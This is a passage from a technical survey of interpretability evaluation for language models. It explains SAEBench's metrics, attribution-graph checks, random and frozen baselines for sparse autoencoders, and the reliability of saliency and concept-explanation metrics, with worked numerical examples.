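Ameisen and colleagues tested connections between latents in graphs for 20 prompts. They ablated each latent in the original model, over three layers starting with its own, and compared the effect on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly. The comparison ignores signs, so it does not test whether the graph correctly shows which latents excite others and which suppress them.

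A broader test applies the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compares how their activations change. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the disturbance moves the original's activation by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. The replacement reproduces most of the original's change but adds a considerable change in a perpendicular direction.

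The agreement gets much worse over further layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can become very wrong, possibly because the local replacement model freezes the normalisation factors that would otherwise limit it. The largest transcoders did slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstructed activations better. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about the next layer or two than about a long chain of steps, though researchers often want to explain long chains.

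Tests of individual explanations gave better results, but they were also easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually disturbed groups of latents, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. They often had to push latents to negative values because switching them off had too little effect.

One example is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the latents for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final digit of 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The results support the claim that the model handles the last digit separately from the rough size of the sum, but not a precise account of how it gets that digit.

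All these tests also hold attention patterns fixed, so they miss any effect that works by changing where the model looks.

The best test of a suspected shortcut is to block what one layer passes to the next while changing nothing else. This is easy in the Boolean model, where each intermediate value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers first have to identify the intermediate value, and a graph that skips the step doesn't show where it is. A per-layer graph of the same prompt can suggest candidates, as it did with the present-tense verbs.

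## SAEBench: what its eight metrics score

An attribution graph explains a single prompt, and checking it takes many separate interventions. Researchers who design SAEs need scores they can compute for hundreds of dictionaries. Many use SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. This is the suite that adapted the Paris and Tokyo swaps for latents.

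They also trained over 200 SAEs to compare, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE has a width of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 between 20 and 640. All SAEs for a given model trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the data cannot explain differences in their scores.

The SAEs come in seven designs, which differ mostly in how they keep few latents active. ReLU SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' values, as in the training loss given earlier, and P-anneal SAEs change the form of that penalty during training. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest latents on each token, while BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number per token. JumpReLU SAEs zero any latent below a learned threshold, and Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. Matryoshka SAEs are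 trained to reconstruct the activation from a small group of latents alone, and also from successively larger groups that each contain the previous one, which encourages the smallest group to represent broad concepts.

### Which metrics run the changed model

All eight metrics start from activations recorded in ordinary runs. Their later steps differ, as Karvonen and colleagues describe in their appendix.

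| Metric | What the evaluator changes | What the score is based on | Runs the changed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces the activation with its reconstruction | The model's next-token loss | Yes |
| RAVEL | Copies latent values from another entity | The model's answers about the entity | Yes |
| Unlearning | Sets latents to negative values | The model's answers to exam questions | Yes |
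| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Sets latents to zero | A classifier's accuracy | No |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Sets latents to zero | Several probes' accuracy | No |
| k-sparse probing | Nothing | The accuracy of a probe trained on a few latents | No |
| Feature absorption | Nothing | How much each latent adds along a probe's direction | No |
| Automated interpretability | Nothing | Another language model's predictions | No |

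Only the top three metrics can show that a reconstruction or a latent affects the model's output. SCR and TPP change latents, but they measure the effect on a separate classifier.

SAEBench uses zero as the ablation value for loss recovered. The score means little without L0. One of the suite's baselines, principal component analysis (PCA), describes activations along their directions of greatest variation and reconstructs them perfectly when all its components are kept. It therefore recovers all of the loss, but with an L0 of about 2,300, the number of dimensions in a Gemma-2-2B activation.

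RAVEL tests the SAEs on cities and Nobel Prize winners. A supervised method that learned both the directions and the choice of what to swap scored 0.87. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports 0.706 for an SAE with 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. An intervention that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so this SAE closes a little over half the gap between that baseline and the supervised result.

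### Making a model forget biology

The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE's latents can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities:

1. Measure how often each latent is active on a set of biology texts and on Wikipedia articles.
2. Discard latents that are active too often on the Wikipedia articles, then select the 10 or 20 that are most often active on the biology texts.
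3. Run the model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects, such as geography. Whenever a selected latent becomes active, set it to a large negative value.
4. Try 16 combinations of settings. Among those that keep accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%, take the one with the lowest accuracy on biology.

The test includes only questions that the intact model answers correctly regardless of the order of the options. Suppose one setting leaves 40% accuracy on biology and 98% on the rest, another leaves 60% and 99.5%, and a third leaves 70% and 99.8%. The result is 60%, because the first setting, which lowers biology accuracy the most, does too much damage elsewhere.

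The unlearning metric tests control more than faithfulness. It sets latents to negative values, which they never take in an ordinary run, so a good result shows that someone can use them to disrupt the model's answers, but not that the model relies on them when it answers normally. Taking the best of 16 settings also inflates every SAE's score. The test covers only one subject because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on just one of the existing unlearning test sets.

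### SCR: removing gender from a classifier

SCR and TPP come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. SCR automates SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and removes the irrelevant ones. One of SCR's tasks is to tell professors from nurses using short biographies:

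1. Train a linear classifier on the activations from a biased set in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession.
2. Train a separate probe to predict gender, and use it to score every latent.
3. Set the n latents with the largest scores, ignoring sign, to zero.
4. Measure how well the biased classifier now identifies professions on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses.

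The score for latent a in step 2 is

score(a) = (d·P) · (mean value on women's biographies − mean value on men's)

where d is the direction that the latent writes and P is the gender probe's direction. For example, a latent for "she" and "her" with d·P = 2 and mean values of 1.5 and 0.1 gets 2 · 1.4 = 2.8. A latent for commas that is equally active on both sets gets 0, whatever its direction.

The final score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation restores:

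SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

All three accuracies are for professions on the balanced set, and A_oracle belongs to a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier gets 65% right, ablating 20 latents raises this to 80%, and the oracle gets 95%, then

SCR = (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.5

The suite has four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. In the Amazon pairs, the misleading signal is whether the review is positive.

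In the 2024 study, a language model also checked whether the selected latents were interpretable and related to the concept. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so SAEBench leaves it out.

Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing because it is a demanding test of whether a few latents contain the whole concept. Zeroing removes the concept only if the evaluator has found all the latents that carry it, whereas pushing one or two latents to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others. They also typically add the SAE's reconstruction error back before passing the activation to the classifier. The classifier can then still use any gender information the latents did not capture, which lowers the score.

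### TPP: damaging one probe and sparing the others

SCR needs texts with two labels, such as profession and gender. TPP works with any set of texts sorted into classes. The evaluator trains one probe per class, finds the latents that contribute most to each probe, and zeroes one class's latents at a time. If A_j is the normal accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij is its accuracy without the latents for class i, then

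TPP = mean of (A_i − A_ii) − mean of (A_j − A_ij) over all pairs with i ≠ j

The first term is the intended damage and the second is the side effects. (The formula printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, which would make a good SAE's score negative.)

Suppose three probes each start with an accuracy of 0.90:

| Latents set to zero | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
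|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Architect | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Attorney | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The intended drops are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25, which average 0.20. The six side effects average 0.02, so TPP is 0.18. A perfect score would be far below 1. If half of the test texts belong to the class, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so a probe that starts at 0.90 can drop by only about 0.40.

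The probes are at the same layer as the SAE, so the evaluator can compute both scores from stored activations. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, TPP takes about two minutes and SCR about six, compared with 45 for RAVEL. But neither score involves the model's later layers. The networks in the tense experiment held information that their task did not need. Gemma might likewise encode a professor's gender without using it to predict the next word, and this would not change the SCR score.

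Both scores also depend on concepts that people chose. In the 2024 study, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these concepts may not match the model's representations. If a model has no separate representation of accountants, a faithful SAE need not contain one either, and its TPP score will be lower as a result.

### Reading latents without changing them

k-sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a concept. The evaluator averages each latent over the tokens of a text and selects the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. A logistic regression trained on only those latents then classifies new texts. SAEBench uses 35 yes/no tasks from five datasets, including the language of a document and the topic of a news article. With one latent, the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents gets 72.2% right in Chanin's runs, and with five it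 gets 85.2%. Probing the raw numbers of the residual stream instead gave Karvonen and colleagues about 65%.

Feature absorption is a problem that the sparsity penalty encourages. The token "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can save an active latent by building "starts with S" into its latent for "short". The general latent for words starting with S then stays off on "short", although its label says that it should be on. The metric measures this with first letters:

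1. For each letter, train a probe on the activations of single tokens, and treat its direction as the model's true direction for that letter.
2. Use k-sparse probing to find the letter's main latents, usually one or a few.
3. On new tokens that the probe classifies correctly, check whether the main latents account for less of the activation along the probe's direction than they should.
4. If so, calculate the share that comes from other latents:

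absorption = other latents' contribution / (main latents' contribution + other latents' contribution)

If the main latent contributes 0.2 on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 0.6, absorption is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Tokens without a shortfall count as 0. SAEBench averages over all tokens and reports one minus the average, so higher is better. With the default settings, any other latent that contributes a positive amount counts, so slight overlaps with unrelated latents can add up.

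An earlier version of the absorption metric ablated each absorbing latent and checked whether the model got worse at spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped that step because it fails in later layers, where the model has already copied the first letter to another position and no longer uses it at the original token. The new version works at every layer, but it cannot distinguish absorption that affects the model from absorption that affects only the SAE.

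The automated interpretability metric tests whether a description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a description. It is then given 14 new passages, four chosen because they activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the average accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents.

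If none of the random passages activates the latent, answering "none" every time gets 10 out of 14 right, or 0.71, so the Gemma Scope SAE's score of 0.839 is less impressive than it looks. The test also doesn't measure how the latent affects the model's output.

### Better reconstruction, worse separation

SAE designers have mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given L0. SAEBench shows that reconstruction is a poor guide to the other scores. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Yet at the L0 values that researchers usually choose, Matryoshka SAEs came first on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and first or nearly first on sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka lead on SCR and absorption at 30% to 40%. P-anneal SAEs also beat Gated ones on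 absorption while recovering less loss.

The Matryoshka design often loses its lead above an L0 of 200, and its advantage on SCR disappears on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The researchers suggest that a small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests. The other recent designs were often hard to tell apart on anything except reconstruction.

Training details can matter as much as the design. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers think the earlier result occurred because many of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated.

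Wider SAEs generally recovered more loss and had more predictable latents, but most designs got worse at separating concepts. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR with a fixed number of ablated latents fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The likely reason is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary divides one broad latent into several narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs keep the broad latents because they train a small group of latents to reconstruct the input without the rest.

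The table shows what this looks like in two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer, using average scores from Chanin.

| Score | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| SCR, 20 latents ablated | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| SCR, 100 latents ablated | 0.347 | 0.364 |

The narrower SAE scores much higher on SCR when the evaluator ablates 20 latents, but not when it ablates 100. This suggests the wider SAE spreads gender and sentiment over more latents rather than failing to isolate them. The two SAEs may also differ in L0, so width might not be the only cause.

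Karvonen and colleagues considered the same explanation for their own SAEs, since 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary. They repeated the comparison with 5 to 500 ablated latents, and most designs still got worse with width. On SCR, ReLU SAEs improved with width but had the lowest scores overall. The researchers trained SAEs of every width on the same amount of text, and they suggest that larger dictionaries might benefit from more training.

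### Comparing at the same L0

No single L0 is best on every metric. Latents tend to be easier to describe at a low L0, while a high L0 improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores are often best in between. TPP and RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200, but SCR scores were not, even though SCR is closely related to TPP. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

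They advise anyone who proposes a new SAE to train several versions with an L0 between 20 and 200, along with comparable versions of an existing design. Invented TPP scores show why:

| Design | L0 of 50 | L0 of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| New | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The new design is better at both settings. But someone who tested only the old design at 150 and the new one at 50 would get 0.16 for the old and 0.12 for the new, and conclude that the old design is better.

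SAEBench also does not combine the eight metrics into one score, because they have different scales and amounts of noise, users care about different things, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. This is the right decision for faithfulness in particular, since in an average, latents that are easier to label could offset worse results on RAVEL, the only metric that tests whether the latents affect the model's answers.

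### When simpler methods win

Several studies have compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) studied classification under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts. According to Chanin's summary, probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression in all these conditions.

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering, or changing a model's internal values to make it write about a chosen concept. It starts from a list of plain-language concepts, generates labelled examples with a language model, and uses another language model to judge the steered text. SAEs steered less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. They also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the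 average with it and adds the result to the model's activations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in 2025 on a safety-related probing task, and announced in the report's title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

These results matter for choosing a tool, but they measure usefulness, not faithfulness. A prompt can steer a model very well without explaining anything about what it computes. An SAE can also describe an activation perfectly and still score lower than a simple probe. Suppose an activation is (x1, x2), where each number is 0 or 1, and an SAE has one latent for each number. The task is to detect x1 OR x2, and all four inputs are equally common. Logistic regression on the activation gets 100% right. A probe limited to one latent gets 75%, because it misses the case where only the other number is 1. The SAE reconstructs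 the activation without error and scores lower only because the task needs two latents.

In other cases, a loss does reveal a fault in the SAE. If the reconstruction leaves out x2, no probe on the latents can recover it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can train an ordinary probe on the full reconstruction. If this probe does as well as one trained on the original activation, the information has survived and is spread over several latents. If it does much worse, the SAE has lost information that was in the original activation. That matters for explaining the model's behaviour only if later layers use the lost information.

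Winning against a baseline would be equally weak evidence of faithfulness, because a latent can detect a concept well without the model using it.

### Later additions

SAEBench's documentation now lists a second version of sparse probing, sae-probes, alongside the original. It is based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues and expands the test from five datasets to 113. It also tries several strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, and selects one by cross-validation, which tests each strength on data held back from training. The larger test can change how two SAEs compare. On the original version, the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents beat the wider one by 3.4 percentage points when the probe used a single latent. On sae-probes, Chanin found that both scored 76.3%.

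*CE-Bench* replaces the language model that judges latents with a fixed calculation. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. For each pair, the benchmark averages every latent over each story, then computes two quantities. Contrast is the largest difference in any latent between the two stories. Independence is how far any latent departs from its usual level across all the pairs. After rescaling,

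score = contrast + independence − 0.25 · sparsity

where a larger sparsity term means that more latents are active. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores on 48 SAEs. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with those same scores, so 0.71 is probably too optimistic for new SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55.

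The calculation gives the same answer every time and takes less compute than querying a language model. But an SAE can score well with one latent that responds strongly to a contrast, even if its other latents are meaningless.

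## Comparing scores with those of random explanations

A benchmark score is hard to judge without knowing what a meaningless explanation would score. If a metric measures faithfulness, a real explanation should score well above one built without any knowledge of the model. Researchers can score a random explanation of a trained model, such as a heat map of pure noise, to find out what score an explanation gets without that knowledge. They can also apply an ordinary explanation method to a model with random weights to find out whether the result depends on anything the model learned in training.

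### Heat maps of randomised networks

Julius Adebayo and colleagues popularized the random-weights test in their 2018 paper *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave different maps once the weights were random. Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive signals back through the network, gave nearly the same map even when the upper layers were random, so its maps could not have explained what those layers had learned. The maps still looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects.

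Later work found the test less conclusive. In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the image tasks, rather than the explanation methods, caused some of the failures. For example, if a picture contains one object on a plain background, any method has little else to highlight. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative, noisy maps do very well on the test because two noisy maps have little in common. They also showed that channels with large activations tend to dominate the output even when the layers above them have random weights, so a faithful map need not change completely.

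### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built random controls for SAEs. They made three baselines by restricting either the SAE's encoder or its decoder:

- The Frozen Decoder gives every latent a random direction that never changes. Only the encoder learns.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, which largely fix in advance what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
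- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and trains both parts. After each training step, it pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

The idea for the Soft-Frozen Decoder came from observing how an ordinary SAE trains. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they started.

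The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each number is an average over three training runs.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
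| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. About 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. These figures come from 200 latents per SAE and a single training run. Some baseline latents responded to coherent themes, such as deadlines, measurements or kindness.

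No single baseline that Korznikov and colleagues tested matches the fully trained SAE on every metric. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but for their headline figures they pick the best baseline separately for each metric. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but scores lower on probing. The Frozen Decoder comes close on probing, but its editing score is only slightly above the score of about 0.5 for an intervention that changes nothing.

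In significance tests over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal. Some of the ties on editing are also uninformative because, at layer 19 of Gemma, neither the trained SAEs (about 0.51) nor the baselines (0.49 to 0.51) edited the model's answers with much success.

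### How random the frozen baselines are

All three baselines train on the model's real activations, so their explanations all use information about the model. Even the Frozen Decoder in the table has fixed directions sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

The right baseline depends on the metric. Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the latents' values, which come from the encoder. The Frozen Decoder's encoder is fully trained, so a good score on these metrics is expected. The Frozen Encoder randomises the encoder instead, and the trained SAE has a clearer lead over it, at 0.721 against 0.638 on probing with one latent. But the trained SAE's score is less impressive than it looks, because this baseline also scores well above the 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some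 will match a concept by chance.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn far more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction being within the allowed angle of a given feature is below 1 in 10^315. This rules out an exact match, but a latent can still turn a long way towards the feature:

new direction = 0.8 · (starting direction) + 0.6 · (any perpendicular direction)

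The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.09. The constraint lets each latent rotate toward a feature of its own until their cosine similarity is about 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with tighter limits. The last row shows the limiting case, the Frozen Decoder with uniformly random directions.

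| Lowest allowed similarity to start | Similarity a latent can gain with a perpendicular feature | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Editing scores drop sharply only when the directions are fixed throughout training. The metric therefore responds to learned directions, although a little learning is enough to get most of the benefit. This is a weaker criticism than the claim that random SAEs do as well as trained ones, but it still matters because the score cannot distinguish directions that match the model's features from those that only partly align with them.

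Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data and examine the gap on each metric separately. They also compared trained SAEs with completely untrained ones on CLIP, a model of images and text, by looking at the pictures that activated each latent. Some trained latents had clearer themes at two of the four layers, but many were ambiguous at the other two.

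### SAEs trained on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept the SAE ordinary and randomised the model. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
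- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance in each weight matrix;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- a control in which the model is trained, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random input vector.

The automated interpretability scores came from a language model that judged, from a latent's description, whether marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Variance explained was also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found that such scores separated trained models from random ones.

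The control suggests that the good scores arise because the network receives the same vector every time a token appears. Even with random weights, this vector leaves a recognisable trace in later layers. When each occurrence of a token gets fresh noise instead, the good scores disappear. In one randomised model, for example, a latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in "Tony Stark", which makes it easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing.

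Heap and colleagues measured this dependence on single tokens with entropy. If p(t) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, then

entropy = − sum over tokens t of p(t) · log p(t)

A latent that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the latents there represented more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the randomised models. Entropy alone cannot serve as a quality score, because the control's latents had high entropy but were incoherent. The trained model differed in having some latents with both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

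Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the random models' scores but do not settle which matters more. Text is already sparse, since any one word or idea is absent from most passages, and random layers may simply preserve this. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few features in new directions. Random layers may also add sparsity. In toy experiments, word vectors became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network. In work on chess models, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. This fits the idea that the data is important. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that words are.

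Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SAEBench, using TopK SAEs at layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing, SCR and the KL score, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. On the supervised tests, the SAEs on the untrained model did about the same as raw activation values or worse. Metrics that require specific concepts, such as a person's profession, can therefore reveal differences between trained and untrained models that automated interpretability largely misses.

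TPP was the exception, with higher scores on the untrained model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against treating this as a fault in the metric. TPP measures how far probes fall from their normal accuracy, and probes on the untrained model start much lower. On the sparse probing tasks, for instance, probes on the full activation were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the untrained one. The designers meant TPP to compare SAEs on the same model, where the probes start from the same accuracy.

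The caution is sound, but the probes' lower starting accuracy does not explain why the untrained model scored higher. A probe that starts at 84% can lose less accuracy before it reaches chance, which should reduce TPP. A more likely reason is that the untrained model identifies professions mainly through single words. Ablating a latent for "attorney" would then damage the attorney probe but not the others, which would raise TPP.

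### Random concepts and a simple surrogate

Computer vision researchers have run the same kind of check on concept-based explanations. These explanations describe each class by a few directions in the model's activations, called concepts, and give each concept a number for its importance. To test whether such an explanation is faithful, an evaluator needs a surrogate, a rule that predicts the model's output from the explanation.

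In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested three such measures on a photograph classifier with 101 classes. They started from an explanation they knew to be perfect, in which each class has one concept, whose direction is that of the class's weight vector in the final layer and whose importance is that vector's length. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the directions too. A sound measure should give the original explanation a perfect score and give worse scores as the explanation becomes more random.

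Their own measure, SURF, uses a linear surrogate:

predicted raw score for class i = sum over concepts k of (importance of k for i) · (strength of k in the activation)

It reports the average error in the raw scores over all classes, and also an error in the probabilities:

probability error = ½ · sum over classes of |model's probability − surrogate's probability|

If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability error is ½ · (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. Checking only whether they agree on the most probable class would miss this difference, because both favor the first class.

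The other two measures come from earlier explanation methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. Both rebuild the activation from the concepts and then run the model's own final layer on the result. ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network to rebuild the activation. The table shows the probability error with each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
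|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Neither of the older surrogates uses the importances, so randomising them doesn't change the scores. ConceptSHAP's surrogate also scores better with a fully random explanation than with the perfect one. The perfect concepts contain everything the final layer needs, so the poor result is probably due to a failure in training the extra network. Whatever the cause, the score depends heavily on that network and not just on the explanation.

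The choice of error measure also matters. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still picked the same winning class as the model 97.5% of the time, although its probabilities were badly wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the winning class would have called the random explanation faithful.

SURF passes the check, but the perfect explanation has the same linear form as SURF's surrogate, so a perfect score was guaranteed. Kumar and Ahuja left deletion tests out of the comparison because they consider them unreliable. SURF also works only at the final layer, where the step from activation to raw scores is linear.

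*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* then scored seven published methods on the same classifier. An SAE had the lowest probability error, 0.195. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had errors of 0.878 and 0.882, close to the 0.883 of a fully random explanation, and CDISCO did worse, at 0.932. Yet CRAFT's surrogate picked the model's top class 90.6% of the time, against 1.3% for the random explanation, so CRAFT's concepts are clearly not random. Its error may be high because SURF multiplies concepts by their importances, whereas CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to each concept and may be on the wrong scale. For another method, MCD, the paper's supplement describes choosing importances that let the surrogate reconstruct the output. Some of the gap between methods may therefore come from differences in the scale of their importances.

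### Finding the reason for a tie

When a real explanation scores no better than a random one, the metric may be insensitive, as with the winning-class test above, or the explanation may contain no information specific to the model. Or the random baseline may contain real structure, as with the "Stark" latent, in which case the explanation can still be informative despite the tie.

Two extra controls can separate these cases. The first is an explanation known to be good, which could come from a model with a known computation or from a dictionary built with labelled concepts. The second is a version of the baseline built after destroying the structure in the data. Heap and colleagues did this by giving each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector. For the frozen SAEs, one could train them on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, then score them on real text.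 The table gives invented scores for the main outcomes.

| Known good explanation | Explanation under test | Baseline | Baseline without data structure | Likely reason for the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | The metric is insensitive |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | The explanation is empty |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | The baseline contains real structure |

Part of this evidence already exists for causal editing. The supervised method in SAEBench scored 0.87, while in the frozen-baseline study the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the Frozen Decoder scored 0.55. This suggests that good explanations can score higher on the metric, and that the trained SAE captures some real information. The trained SAE's tie with the Soft-Frozen Decoder most resembles the last row, since that baseline also learned from real activations.

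In that last case, the evaluator can repeat the test on a model with random weights. If the explanation scores just as well there, the score is not evidence that the explanation captures anything the model learned. The explanation could still be faithful. For example, a latent for the token "Stark" may accurately describe the activations of both a trained and an untrained model, but it doesn't show what training changed.

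## Checking metrics for noise and against known answers

A random baseline shows how high a meaningless explanation can score, but not whether a metric would give the same score on a second run (what psychological testing calls reliability) or whether a higher score means a better explanation (validity).

Tomsett and colleagues applied this distinction to heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They adapted three checks from psychological testing:

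- Inter-rater reliability asks whether different images rank the attribution methods in the same order.
- Inter-method reliability asks whether an image that scores high with one attribution method also scores high with the others.
- Internal consistency asks whether different metrics agree about the same method.

Suppose a deletion test scores method A above method B on 51 images and below it on 49. One method may still have the higher average over all 100 images, but that average is a poor guide to which method will score higher on the next image. This doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, because A could really be more faithful on some images and B on others.

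*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts the first two checks and treats reliability as a necessary condition for validity. Tomsett and colleagues left out a fourth standard check, which is to repeat the same test, because their classifiers and attribution methods gave the same result every time. SAEBench scores change from run to run, so repeating the test is very important for SAEs.

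### Running the same evaluation again

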